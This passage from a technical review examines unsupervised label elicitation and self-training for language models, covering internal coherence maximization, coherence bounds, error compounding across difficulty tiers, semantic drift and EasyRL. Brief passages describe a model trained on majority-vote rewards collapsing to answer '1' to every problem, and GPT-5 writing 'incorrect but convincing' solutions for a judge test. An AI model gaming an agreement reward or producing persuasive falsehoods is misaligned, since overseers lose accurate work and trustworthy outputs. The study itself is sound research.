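where *α* sets the balance and usually starts at 50. The sum in *I*(*D*) runs over pairs in both orders, so a contradictory pair costs 2 points. At *α* = 50, that is about the cost of lowering the probability of one label from 52% to 50%. With so small a penalty, it is not surprising that maximizing the score alone left many contradictions in place. The algorithm also repairs them directly.

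Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the algorithm searches step by step.

1. Give random labels to a few random items, typically eight, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick an item, which may already have a label. Unlabeled items that share a consistency rule with labeled ones come up more often.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in view of all the other labels.
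4. If this creates a contradiction, try every permitted combination of labels for the two items and choose the one with the highest score.
5. Keep the change if the score has risen. If the score has fallen by Δ, keep the change with probability e^(−Δ/*T*). Return to step 2.

The "temperature" *T* starts at 10 and falls during the search. A change that lowers the score by 2 points has an 82% chance of being accepted at the first step and about a 21% chance at the thousandth. This technique, simulated annealing, lets a search move through worse solutions early on so that it does not settle on the first passable one.

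The number of random starting labels matters. With none, the model has no examples of the task and its labels are close to random. When every item starts with a label, either random or guessed by the model one item at a time, the search often gets stuck, probably because each new label then depends on a prompt full of noisy labels, and correcting one item barely changes the prompt for the next. The large-scale variant also starts from guesses for the whole dataset, but it relabels a large part of the data at once. With eight random labels, the labels that the model has chosen in light of one another soon outnumber the random ones, and the search can return to the early items and change their labels.

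In one test on questions about common misconceptions, all the starting labels were wrong, and accuracy fell only moderately. Starting with correct labels gave about the same average accuracy as starting with random ones. The few starting labels, which the search could overwrite, had little influence on the concept it settled on. This is reassuring when the starting labels may be wrong, but less so when trusted labels are meant to guide the search.

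### Where the method worked and where it did not

The table compares models fine-tuned on labels from internal coherence maximization with models fine-tuned on the datasets' own labels. It also gives the best result for contrast-consistent search where the paper reports one.

| Task | Internal coherence maximization | Dataset labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school math problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
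| Is this answer true or a misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | not reported |

Human annotators were right only about 60% of the time on the blog posts, so people could not have supplied good labels for this task. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* also describes an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, trained with a reward model that was itself trained without human labels. On average, the assistant matched one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on math and code. Some later reruns of the method failed.

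The result on misconceptions is the most directly relevant to wrong rules, because a model could label statements by whether many people believe them rather than whether they are true. Those labels would also agree with one another, and popular beliefs appear constantly in the text that language models learn from. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model still ended up close to the truth, so models do not always follow the popular rule. The test cannot show whether a model labels what is true or what an expert would say is true, because experts know the answers to these questions.

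The remaining errors were probably not random. Labels from the method gave much better results than correct labels randomly corrupted to the same accuracy. The paper suggests that its labels may better fit the model's own understanding of the task. Such a fit would help when that understanding is nearly right, but we would also expect it if the model were consistently applying a slightly wrong concept.

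The same paper includes a test designed to be impossible, in which the developer is assumed to prefer poems that mention the sun. Each item is a pair of poems, only one of which contains the word "sun", and the model is told only to judge which poem is better. Internal coherence maximization scored no better than chance. No method could have guessed this preference without labels, so the failure itself proves little, but it does show that the algorithm will return a full set of labels for a concept it has not found. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of the work, Wen, Ankner and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives limited control over how the resulting model behaves and still needs people to specify the task. It also works poorly with long inputs, since many examples have to fit in one prompt.

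### Two labelings with nearly the same score

Six invented arguments show how close the right and wrong labels can be. Items 1 to 3 are easy and have seed labels. Items 5 and 6 argue for opposite conclusions from the same premises, so they cannot both be valid. Each percentage is the probability the model gives a label after reading the other five labels in its column.

| Item | Labeled by validity | Labeled by persuasiveness |
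|---|---|---|
| 1. A textbook syllogism | true, 95% | true, 95% |
| 2. An obvious fallacy | false, 95% | false, 95% |
| 3. A two-line algebra proof | true, 95% | true, 95% |
| 4. A polished proof with a hidden gap | false, 80% | true, 82% |
| 5. A clumsy but correct proof | true, 75% | false, 75% |
| 6. An elegant but flawed proof of the opposite | false, 80% | true, 80% |
| Mutual predictability (natural logarithms) | −0.888 | −0.863 |
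| Contradictions | 0 | 0 |
| Score with *α* = 50 | −44.4 | −43.2 |

The wrong labeling scores 1.2 points higher, entirely because of the two-point difference in probability on item 4. A stray mistake lowers the score far more. Changing item 3 to "false" in the validity column would reduce that column's score to about −192, even if the other probabilities stayed the same. The score is therefore very good at removing scattered errors but nearly useless for choosing between these two columns.

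The search would not move from one column to the other either, because it assigns each item only the label to which the model gives the higher probability, and in both columns every item already has that label. The search will therefore keep whichever pattern it reaches first.

One trusted label on item 4 would settle the matter, because marking it "false" in the persuasiveness column would lower that score to about −119. But item 4 is hard, and experts who missed the gap would mark it "true".

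### The best case for coherence

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* offers the most developed argument that coherent labels should tend to be true. It treats a complete set of answers as a message to compress. If a model can already guess an answer from the ones before it, a code based on the model's predictions needs few bits to record it. The paper defines the coherence of a set of answers *π* as

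*χ*(*π*) = Σ log₂ *p*(answer *n* | answers 1 to *n* − 1).

The *description length* of the whole set is then −*χ*(*π*) bits. Mutual predictability uses all the other answers instead of only the earlier ones. The two measures are close when there are enough examples that adding a few more makes little difference.

Short descriptions matter because few sets of answers have them. If a set with a short description also fits many trusted labels, luck is an unlikely explanation. The paper makes this precise. Suppose there are *N* trusted labels, and let *δ* be the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. With probability 1 − *δ*, the accuracy of any set of answers on the whole pool differs from its accuracy on the trusted items by at most

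√[(−2*χ*(*π*) + log₂ e + log₂(1/*δ*)) / 2*N*].

For answers with a description length of 200 bits, 1,000 trusted labels and a 1% risk, this comes to 45 percentage points. Narrowing it to 10 points would take about 20,400 trusted labels.

The main theorem concerns which model to use as the *prior*, the source of the probabilities. If a developer chooses the answers that do best on the trusted labels after subtracting a penalty for description length, the theorem gives a minimum accuracy for those answers. This minimum is highest when the prior is as close as possible to the process that generates the true answers. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures this closeness as the extra code length from using the wrong probabilities. A model pretrained on a vast amount of text is usually the closest prior available.

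The theorem applies only when *δ* is so small that log₂(1/*δ*) is much larger than the description length. For a 200-bit set of answers, *δ* must be far below 1 in 2²⁰⁰. The theorem also assumes that the order of the examples does not affect their total probability, which is only approximately true of language models. The paper acknowledges that a worst-case guarantee does not show that coherence beats other methods in practice.

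For self-training from easy seeds, the proof's most important assumption is that the trusted items are a uniform random sample of the whole pool. Easy seeds don't meet this assumption. The bound still holds if it is applied only to the easy items, but then it guarantees nothing about the hard ones.

The theory predicts failure in two circumstances that fit this case. One is when the true answers are less coherent under the prior than an average set of answers drawn from it. The guarantee is then vacuous, and the process may settle on answers that are coherent but false. True answers that are more coherent than average can still rank below false ones, as in the six-item example, where the validity labels are far more coherent than a typical set but come second. The theory also predicts failure when the unlabeled items have little in common with the examples the prior is based on, and the loss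 of accuracy can then be arbitrarily large.

The paper responds to the worry about coherent falsehoods by arguing that most false systems of belief conflict with something a pretrained model has already learned. Description length partly supports this argument for the two rules. "Valid" is a simple rule, whereas "persuasive to experts" is the same rule plus a list of experts' mistakes, which takes more bits to describe. The advantage shrinks if the mistakes are regular, for example if polish reliably hides gaps. It may vanish if the model was trained on so much text about what experts accept that it can predict their mistakes with almost no extra bits. The paper does not settle whether the available signals are enough to single out the truth.

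Its experiments are encouraging but do not test this directly. In one, GPT-5 wrote honest solutions and "incorrect but convincing" ones to groups of about five related math problems. A judge model with only 0.6 billion parameters gave higher probability to the deceptive solutions when it scored them separately. The honest solutions scored higher when the judge measured how much the solutions in a group helped predict one another. The setup did not require the deceptive solutions to share one wrong rule, so they may have been closer to scattered errors.

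In another experiment, when the prior had been trained on human preferences, coherence matched the quality of models' answers less well as the prior grew larger. Quality was measured by a ranking based on people's votes, which don't show whether an answer is true or just persuasive.

In a third experiment, only coherence guided the answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly rewrote its answers to 12 scientific and 4 emotional questions, each time with the other answers in view. The answers became more alike by taking on the style of the emotional minority, and after 2,048 rounds the model was answering questions about photosynthesis in the style of emotional support. The paper calls the setup lightly cherry-picked, and the experiment measured style without checking correctness.

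### Self-consistent models and clinical mistakes

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested ten models to see whether those that agree with themselves are also more reliable. In each test, a model produces something with a stated property and then judges whether it has that property. For example, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, and then answers the new question. In the clinical part, they compared the results with how often each model repeated mistakes that physicians had confirmed.

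Across 440 combinations of a model and a medical concept, greater self-consistency went with more mistakes. In a regression that controlled for accuracy on medical exam questions, the odds of a mistake were roughly three times as high at perfect self-consistency as at chance level (a coefficient of 1.116, *p* = 0.036). A model can evidently apply the same flawed idea of good medical advice when it writes an answer and when it checks one.

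The link held only between models. Within a single model, mistakes were not more common on the concepts it applied most consistently (*p* = 0.66). The study is observational, and much of the effect depended on one test, in which a model produces and then recognizes a correct answer with incomplete reasoning. A model that tends to approve whatever it reads could look self-consistent on some of these tests, and Mancoridis and Hitzig say that separating this tendency from actual self-consistency needs more work.

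Their measure also differs from mutual predictability because it compares two responses about one item, not patterns across many items. The finding is a reason not to choose a model to label hard items just because its responses are consistent. It gives little indication of whether, for a given model, the more coherent of two sets of labels is the better one.

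## How errors grow as labeling moves from easy to hard items

When a model labels progressively harder items, its wrong labels on easier items become training data for the harder ones. Some of these errors disappear because the correct labels around them outweigh them, while others spread. To compare the two cases, we can group the items into tiers by their distance from the seed labels, with tier 1 just beyond the seeds. The model trains on its own labels for each tier before it labels the next.

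### Fresh errors and inherited errors

Let *e_k* be the share of wrong labels in tier *k*, and suppose that

*e_k* = *a* + *b* · *e_(k−1)*, with *e_0* = 0 for the seeds.

The fresh error *a* is the share the model would get wrong even if every earlier label were correct. The multiple *b* is the number of wrong labels that each wrong label in one tier causes in the next, if the tiers are equally large. With an invented fresh error of 2%, the share of wrong labels develops like this:

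| Tier | Multiple 0.5 | Multiple 1 | Multiple 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 3.0% | 4% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 3.5% | 6% | 9.5% |
| 4 | 3.8% | 8% | 16.3% |
| 5 | 3.9% | 10% | 26.4% |

If the multiple *b* is below 1, the error settles at *a*/(1 − *b*), which is 4% when *b* is 0.5. If *b* is 1.5, nearly all the labels would be wrong by the eighth tier.

In practice, the fresh error probably rises, since wrong majorities become more common on harder questions, and the multiple is unlikely to stay constant either. If the fresh error stays at 2% but the multiple is 0.5 up to tier 3 and 1.5 after that, the error rates for tiers 1 to 5 are 2%, 3%, 3.5%, 7.3% and 12.9%. To a developer who could check only the first three tiers, the error rate would seem to level off near 4%.

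### When every step can multiply the error

The closest theory concerns data that change over time. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, used a network to classify photographs of American high school seniors by gender. A network trained on labeled pictures from 1905 to 1935 was 98% accurate on other pictures from those years but only 75% accurate on pictures from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the later pictures raised the 75% to 77%, while self-training through the intermediate years in order raised it to 84%. Tiers of difficulty could play the same role as the intermediate years.

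For linear classifiers with two classes, Kumar and colleagues prove that one step of self-training satisfies

new loss ≤ [2 / (1 − *ρR*)] · old loss + *α*\* + (4*BR* + √(2 log(2/*δ*))) / √*n*.

The loss is an average between 0 and 1 that counts each wrong answer as 1 and each narrowly correct answer as a fraction. The distance *ρ* is the farthest that any data point moves in one step, and 1/*R* is the margin, the target gap between the data and the classifier's boundary. The term *α*\* is the lowest loss that any allowed classifier could reach on the new data. The last term covers sampling error, where *n* is the number of unlabeled examples, *B* limits the size of the inputs and *δ* is the chance that the bound fails.

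This has the same form as the recurrence, with a multiple of at least 2. Over *T* steps, with *β* = 2/(1 − *ρR*) and a starting loss of *α_0*, the bound becomes

final loss ≤ *β*^(*T*+1) · [*α_0* + (4*BR* + √(2 log(2*T*/*δ*))) / √*n*].

If each step moves the data by a fifth of the margin, *β* is 2.5. With a starting loss of 1%, the bound on the loss reaches 98% after four steps, even with unlimited unlabeled data. With more steps it exceeds 100% and no longer limits the loss.

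Kumar and colleagues also construct a case in which the loss grows exponentially, roughly doubling every two steps until it reaches 50%, so exponential growth is not just an artifact of a loose upper bound. They also show that if the data do not shift, the loss grows at most linearly with the number of steps. If each class forms a round, normally distributed cloud, a classifier that starts out nearly optimal and has unlimited unlabeled data becomes optimal for each new stage, so errors disappear instead of accumulating.

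The exponential bound depends on three main assumptions, and hard items could break any of them.

- **Small steps.** Every point must move by less than the margin. A tier that needs a new idea, such as the first problems with brackets, may have no close counterpart in the tier before.
- **A good classifier at every stage.** Some classifier of the permitted kind must fit each tier well. A model that cannot represent the correct rule for hard items has a large *α*\*, however good its training labels are.
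- **A constant share of each class.** If the task is to judge whether a proposed solution is correct, the share of correct solutions will usually fall as the problems get harder.

The type of small step also matters. In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on digits turned by about 60 degrees. Self-training on digits turned a little further at each stage gave 88% accuracy, while pooling all the unlabeled digits gave 38%. When they replaced the intermediate angles with mixtures of nearly upright and fully turned digits, adding more of the turned ones at each stage, accuracy was 33.5%, about the same as self-training directly on the turned digits. If difficulty works like rotation, gradually adding very hard items to a pool of easy ones will not help much, because the model needs items of intermediate difficulty.

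A later bound is less pessimistic about the number of steps. Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, relax several of the assumptions and obtain

final error ≤ *ε_0* + O(*T*Δ + *T*/√*n*) + Õ(1/√(*nT*)).

Here *ε_0* is the starting error, Δ is the average distance between neighboring stages, and O and Õ omit constants and logarithms. Each step now adds to the starting error instead of multiplying it, as in the middle column of the table. The two results are compatible because the newer bound adds error for every shift even when the starting classifier is perfect. Some terms rise with *T* and one falls, so a moderate number of steps should work best. In experiments on four datasets, the final error fell and then rose as Wang and colleagues added steps.

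The distance Δ between tiers covers the correct labels as well as the inputs, and a systematic error would do its damage when the relation between the two changes. Suppose polished proofs are nearly always valid in the easy tiers but often contain hidden gaps in the hard ones. The proofs may look much the same across tiers, yet Δ is large because the relation between appearance and validity has changed. A developer without correct labels for the hard proofs could not measure that change.

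### When correct neighbors outvote wrong labels

The multiple can be below 1 only if something removes inherited errors. In *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) find that the structure of the data can do this. Two items are neighbors if small permitted changes, such as slightly altering a picture, could make them identical. Training rewards the new model for matching the pseudo-labels and penalizes it if such a change to an item alters its answer.

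The main assumption is *expansion*. Let *P_i*(*V*) be the share of class *i* that lies in a set *V*, and let *N*(*V*) be the set of all neighbors of items in *V*. The data satisfy (*a*, *c*)-expansion if every set with *P_i*(*V*) ≤ *a* has

*P_i*(*N*(*V*)) ≥ min(*c* · *P_i*(*V*), 1).

Suppose any small set of items in a class has a neighborhood at least *c* times as large as the set. If *c* is 5 and 10 items in a class of 100 have wrong pseudo-labels, those 10 have a neighborhood of at least 50 items, at least 40 of which have correct labels. A model that treats neighbors alike can keep the 10 errors only by contradicting those 40 correct labels. Correcting the errors contradicts only 10 labels, so training favors the correction. A smaller cluster of errors can survive, because the neighborhood of two mislabeled items might contain only 10 items, all of them mislabeled.

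Wei and colleagues need fewer than a third of the pseudo-labels in every class to be wrong, and an expansion factor above 3. They also need the classes to be well separated, so that only a small share *μ* of items could change their correct label under a permitted change. The error of the new model is then at most

[2 / (*c* − 1)] · (error of the pseudo-labels) + [2*c* / (*c* − 1)] · *μ*,

where *c* is the expansion factor or, if smaller, 1 divided by the worst error rate in any class. With *c* = 5 and *μ* = 0.8%, this gives exactly the multiple of 0.5 and the fresh error of 2% from the first column of the table. But the bound starts from the pseudo-labels' error on the new tier itself, so it leaves out any jump in error when the model first meets harder items.

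Systematic errors threaten all of these conditions. The limit of one third applies to each class separately, so a low overall error rate doesn't guarantee that every class meets it. Suppose a tier has 80 valid proofs and 20 flawed ones, and the model labels every valid proof correctly but accepts 12 of the flawed ones. Then 12% of all labels are wrong, but 60% of the labels on flawed proofs are wrong, and in that class wrongly labeled neighbors may outnumber correctly labeled ones. Separation is also doubtful, since changing one sign can make a valid proof invalid.

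Expansion fails if the neighbors of a mislabeled item are mislabeled for the same reason. Rewording a polished proof with a hidden gap usually produces another polished proof with the same gap, and a model that judges by polish will mislabel both. Whether expansion holds therefore depends on which changes are allowed when generating neighbors. In the invented arithmetic pool, working from left to right gives 20 for 2 + 3 × 4 but the correct 14 for 3 × 4 + 2. Counting reordered sums as neighbors would expose this error, but changing only the spacing would not. For persuasive proofs, a useful change would have to make the gap visible without altering the argument, which may be as hard as checking the proof.

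In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) show that a strong "student" model trained on labels from a weak "teacher" can correct the teacher's mistakes if it cannot reproduce them without making additional errors. Their teacher is a rule that labels a movie review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if it occurs less often, and otherwise gives no label. A student given only word counts could copy this rule exactly without improving on it. Lang and colleagues instead gave their student a pretrained network's numerical summary of the text.

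The student corrected many of the teacher's errors on negative reviews but not on positive ones. The teacher mislabeled 11% of negative reviews, and the student at most 4% over five training runs. On positive reviews, the teacher's error was 33% and the student's was up to 35%. The measured expansion, defined somewhat differently from that of Wei and colleagues, was 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones. On reviews that the teacher had left unlabeled, the student's error reached 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones, well below the 50% expected from guessing. In the theory, this success again depends on neighbors, because the unlabeled reviews need enough correctly labeled ones nearby.

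In self-training, the student and teacher are usually the same model or close copies, so the student can easily reproduce the teacher's mistakes. The student is therefore less likely to correct those mistakes than in the movie experiment, unless the training adds something such as a penalty for inconsistent answers.

### Why repetition first helps and then hurts

Repeated self-labeling is a source of error even when the items don't get harder. Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, analyze this effect in linear regression, where a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of features. They fit the first model to labels with random noise. In each later round, they draw new inputs, label them with the previous model's predictions and fit a new model to those labels alone. There are more features than examples, so many sets of weights fit equally well, and the method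 picks the set with the smallest overall size.

As a result, each new model recovers only the part of the old weights that affects predictions on the new inputs, and the rest is permanently lost. Random noise from the first fit is spread over all directions in feature space, so every round removes much of it. Wu and colleagues call this *denoising*. Each round removes less of the true signal if it lies along a direction in which the inputs vary strongly, because the signal can then be recovered from almost any batch of inputs. A little is still lost each round, which they call *signal forgetting*.

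In the simplest case, the true weights have squared size *r*² and lie along one direction, in which the inputs have variance *s*. In every other direction the variance is 1. Let *τ* be the number of features per example, minus 1, and let *σ*² be the variance of the original noise. After *t* rounds, the expected squared error is the sum of a systematic part,

*B_t* = *r*² *s* [1 − (*s*/(*s* + *τ*))^(*t*+1)]²,

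and a stochastic part,

*V_t* = *V_(t−1)* / (1 + *τ*) + *τr*² *s*^(2*t*+1) / (*s* + *τ*)^(2*t*+2),

which starts at *V_0* = *σ*²/*τ* + *τsr*²/(*s* + *τ*)². The systematic part comes from forgetting and grows with every round. The stochastic part comes from noise and the random choice of inputs, and it shrinks toward zero. With *s* = 25 and *r*², *σ*² and *τ* all equal to 1, the formulas give these rounded values:

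| Rounds of self-training | Systematic error | Stochastic error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.91 |

Two rounds give the lowest total error. Noise falls quickly at first, but soon there is little left to remove, while the loss of signal speeds up. If the process went on forever, the weights would shrink to zero and the total error would reach 25.

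When the signal has several parts, those along low-variance directions shrink fastest. With *τ* = 1, a part along a direction with variance 25 keeps 89% of its original weight after two rounds, while one along a direction with variance 2 keeps 30%. This is a concern for hard items if they depend on features that vary little across the pool, such as the rare signs of a hidden gap.

The model in this analysis starts with random noise, not a wrong rule, but the same mechanism suggests that self-training would leave a wrong rule in place if it relied on a prominent feature. Each round keeps or discards a direction according to how much the inputs vary along it, regardless of whether the direction is correct. An incorrect weight on a feature such as polish would therefore survive about as well as a correct one, while self-training removed the scattered errors around it.

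Linear regression is very different from a language model, and the analysis leaves out selection rules and harder tiers. But Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in a deep network that classified small photographs. When the original labels were moderately noisy, the test error fell and then rose over the rounds, and the period of improvement lasted longer when the noise was heavy.

### Semantic drift

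Researchers met the same problem in the 2000s in programs that expanded short lists of words. A developer gives the program a few seed words from a category. The program finds phrases that often surround them, uses those phrases to find more words, and repeats. As the list grows, its meaning can move away from that of the seeds. Murphy and Curran call this *semantic drift* in *Experiments in Mutual Exclusion Bootstrapping*, a term that goes back to a 2007 paper by Curran and colleagues.

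McIntosh and Curran (2009), in *Reducing semantic drift with bagging and distributional similarity*, give the example of a list of female first names that drifts into flowers after the program adds Iris and Rose. Both belong on the list, but they also appear in phrases about flowers, and those phrases then lead the program to add flowers that are not women's names. Even a filter that removed every wrong label would have kept Iris and Rose, so drift can begin before the program mislabels anything.

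McIntosh and Curran measured how accuracy declined as a program added terms to ten biomedical categories, including drugs and diseases, starting from five seeds each. The categories competed for terms, which makes drift less likely. Experts judged the terms the program added. With the better of two methods, 90.3% of the first 200 terms were correct, compared with 82.3% of terms 401 to 600 and 62.0% of terms 801 to 1,000. The choice of seeds affected accuracy even in the first 100 terms. Across ten sets of randomly chosen correct seeds, average precision (the share of added terms that were correct) over those terms ranged from 79.3% to 93.5%.

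The Never-Ending Language Learner, a program that collected facts from the web, showed a similar decline on a much larger scale. It started with 123 categories, such as cities and birds, and 55 relations, such as which athlete plays which sport, each with 10 to 15 seed examples (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010, *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*). Four components proposed new facts, and the program accepted a fact if one component assigned it more than 90% confidence or if several components proposed it. The program then retrained the components on everything it had accepted.

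After 67 days it had accepted 242,453 facts. Judges checked 100 from each third of the run:

| Rounds | Facts accepted | Estimated precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% |

The program accepted as fact that Dublin Airport is a city in Ireland. It never withdrew anything it had accepted, so every such mistake remained available as training data. It also kept adding facts at almost the same rate while their quality fell, so the rate gave little warning of the decline.

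The error rate rose by 19 percentage points between the first two periods and by 14 between the last two. The samples of 100 are too small to show whether the growth was slowing. The figures also don't separate errors inherited from earlier rounds from new ones. Both programs accepted the best-supported candidates first, so the later ones were probably harder to judge regardless of earlier errors. Separating the two causes would require correcting all the early facts and running the later rounds again.

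Carlson and colleagues expected the program to need some help from people and planned for 10 to 15 minutes of it a day, although they used less in this run. Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues reported in *Never-Ending Learning* (2018) that the program by then held about 120 million facts and that its daily task included removing old incorrect ones.

### What counts as a harder item

The idea of tiers assumes that a developer can put items in order of difficulty. Kordi and colleagues, whose 2025 study of transfer between ten bands of difficulty came up earlier, show how much depends on the measure. They used item response theory, which comes from educational testing. It estimates an ability *θ* for each model and a difficulty *β* for each question so that the probability of a correct answer is

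1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *β*))).

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a question has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and one more unit of ability raises this to 73%. The estimates for each of the six datasets used answers from more than 4,000 models.

Kordi and colleagues trained on correct answers, so their results show the fresh error without any inherited errors. There was almost no transfer on grade-school science questions. On school arithmetic problems, transfer was moderate for Qwen models but mostly absent for Llama models.

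Since transfer worked best between neighboring bands, small steps should keep the fresh error low. But small steps also require more tiers, which creates more chances for inherited errors to multiply. Kordi and colleagues trained on only one band at a time, so their results leave open whether moving through the bands in order would help.

Their estimates correlate only weakly with most human measures of difficulty, and the correlation varies between datasets. On one set of competition mathematics problems, questions with longer answers tended to be harder for models, with a rank correlation of 0.56 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). On a broad set of exam questions, the correlation was −0.28. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty at 0.49 on the school arithmetic problems and −0.08 on the competition problems.

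An item can therefore be hard for people but easy for the model, or the reverse. The error rate beyond the seeds depends on difficulty for the model, which a developer cannot measure directly without correct labels. Loops such as EasyRL have to use indirect measures, usually the model's confidence or how well several of its answers to the same item agree.

Confidence can be a poor substitute. Kordi and colleagues used thousands of models partly because a single model's estimate of its own ability is often wrong. In the first round on the invented pool, the selection rule accepted the wrong answer to 17 × 6 and held back the correct answer to 2 + 3 × 4, because the model answered 17 × 6 more consistently.

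A developer who sorts items by confidence will therefore put some of the model's most confident mistakes into the first tier, where they can spread through every later tier. In the recurrence with a multiple of 1.5, one wrong label in tier 1 leads to about five in tier 5, whereas one in tier 4 leads to one or two.

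## Experiments that expand from easy labels in language models

EasyRL comes closest to a direct test of labeling that moves from easy problems to hard ones. Yu and colleagues took 20,000 mathematics problems rated for difficulty on a scale from 1 to 10. They kept the answers to 2,000 problems rated 3.0 to 4.5 as seed labels and withheld the answers to 18,000 rated 5.0 to 10.0, so every unlabeled problem was harder than every seed.

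The method has three stages.

1. Train the model on the 2,000 seeds with GRPO, using the true answers for the rewards.
2. Have the model answer each unlabeled problem twice. If the two answers match, that answer becomes the pseudo-label. If they differ, show the model both answers and ask it to pick the correct one or solve the problem again. Keep some of these second-look answers and put the other problems off until later.
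3. Train on the seeds together with the new pseudo-labels, then return to stage 2 with only the problems put off.

The main experiments ran three rounds of the last two stages. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialized in mathematics, the average score on five mathematics tests developed like this:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 38.5% |
| Easy labels only | 43.3% |
| EasyRL, one round | 45.3% |
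| EasyRL, two rounds | 46.6% |
| EasyRL, three rounds | 50.6% |
| True labels for all 20,000 problems | 49.5% |

On these figures, EasyRL with labels for a tenth of the problems did slightly better than ordinary training with labels for all of them. It is safer to treat the two as roughly tied, because two of the five tests are very small. More than nine tenths of the gain between the second and third rounds came from four extra correct answers on a 30-problem test and two on a 40-problem test. Ordinary training with all the labels scored higher on three of the five tests. When Yu and colleagues repeated EasyRL with smaller and larger shares of labeled problems, the same model's average score ranged from 47.1% to 49.1%.

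It is also unclear how much of the gain is new skill. The standard instruction-tuned version of the same Qwen model scored 48.7% without EasyRL. A small Llama model gained much less, rising from 21.4% to 24.9%, and easy labels alone brought it to 23.6%. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) cites evidence that even random rewards improve some base models, so a higher score does not prove that the pseudo-labels taught the model anything.

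The ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, give somewhat better evidence that the labels mattered. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the full method averaged 47.2% on six tests, including an added test of graduate-level science. It averaged 43.7% without the warm-up on easy labels and 45.6% with only one round of pseudo-labeling. The average fell most, to 43.3%, when ordinary unsupervised reinforcement learning replaced the selected pseudo-labels after the warm-up.

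### Mostly wrong labels and a better model

The model improved even though most of its pseudo-labels were wrong. The last column below combines the reported figures with the 2,000 correct seeds, which stayed in the training set throughout.

| Round | Pseudo-labels added | Correct | Average difficulty | Wrong labels as a share of the training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,844 | 41% | 6.6 | 47% |
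| 2 | 4,289 | 29% | 6.7 | 48% |
| 3 | 1,055 | 14% | 7.4 | 30% |

Accuracy fell from tier to tier, probably mostly because the leftover problems were harder. Errors multiplying across tiers could also cause such a decline, but when Yu and colleagues had the later models label the full pool again, accuracy rose from 41% to about 46%, so the later models were better labelers overall. Only a rerun with corrected early labels could confirm that the harder problems caused most of the decline.

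Yu and colleagues report accuracy by difficulty only in a graph. They say that accuracy drops steeply on harder problems for a model without self-training and stays steadier with self-training, which also improves accuracy on problems rated 9.0 to 10.0.

EasyRL trains on a wrong label for only one round, because it never relabels a problem once it has accepted an answer, and the next round's training set contains only the seeds and the new pseudo-labels. The error can still persist in the weights. The most direct way to measure confirmation bias would be to check whether the final model gives the same wrong answers more often than before, but the reported results do not include this measurement.

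Three things may have limited the damage. The pseudo-labels became fewer as they got worse, so the seeds' share of the training set grew from a fifth to about two thirds. The labels also stayed fixed within a round, and Rahman and colleagues had found that Qwen models tolerate many fixed wrong labels in mathematics. Finally, if the model almost never repeats a wrong pseudo-label, all its sampled answers to that problem usually earn the same reward, and under GRPO the problem then has no effect on training.

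The rule for keeping disagreements uses the entropy of the sampled answers, −Σ *p* log *p*, to measure uncertainty, where *p* is the share of samples giving each answer. It keeps a problem if the entropy is at most 0.3. With two samples, the entropy is 0 if they match and ln 2, about 0.69, if they differ, so a literal cutoff of 0.3 would reject every disagreement.

The paper's appendix describes the 0.3 differently, as the share of disagreements to keep, starting with the lowest entropy. The counts fit this description. A 1.5-billion-parameter model gave matching answers on 2,975 problems, and adding 30% of the other 15,025 gives the reported total of 7,483. About 60% of that model's first pseudo-labels therefore came from problems on which its two answers differed. But any two differing answers have the same entropy, so the selection among these problems must have been arbitrary or based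 on something else.

Yu and colleagues ran the smaller model for five rounds. Its average score rose from 37.1% to 40.3% in the first three, then went to 40.4% in the fourth and 39.5% in the fifth. They suggest that noise from the pseudo-labels had accumulated. That may be so, but the final drop came mostly from two problems on the 40-problem test, while scores on two larger tests kept rising.

### Majority-vote rewards on harder and easier problems

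Shafayat and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model without any seed labels. At each step the model answered 16 problems 32 times each, and training rewarded answers that matched the majority. When the model trained on DAPO, a set of 17,398 competition problems, its accuracy on three separate tests at first rose about as fast as with true labels. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps at about double the starting model's accuracy, then fell sharply. By step 1,200 the model was giving the answer 1 to every problem.

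On DAPO, the decline began before the model had seen every problem once. On MATH, an easier set of 12,000 problems, it began after more than two full passes, or about 1,500 steps. Shafayat and colleagues hypothesize that collapse comes sooner on harder data, where optimizing for agreement may be easier than learning to solve the problems. Training on a third set, of 919 older competition problems, showed no collapse in ten passes, but these took only about 570 steps, so the run ended around the point where the decline on DAPO began.

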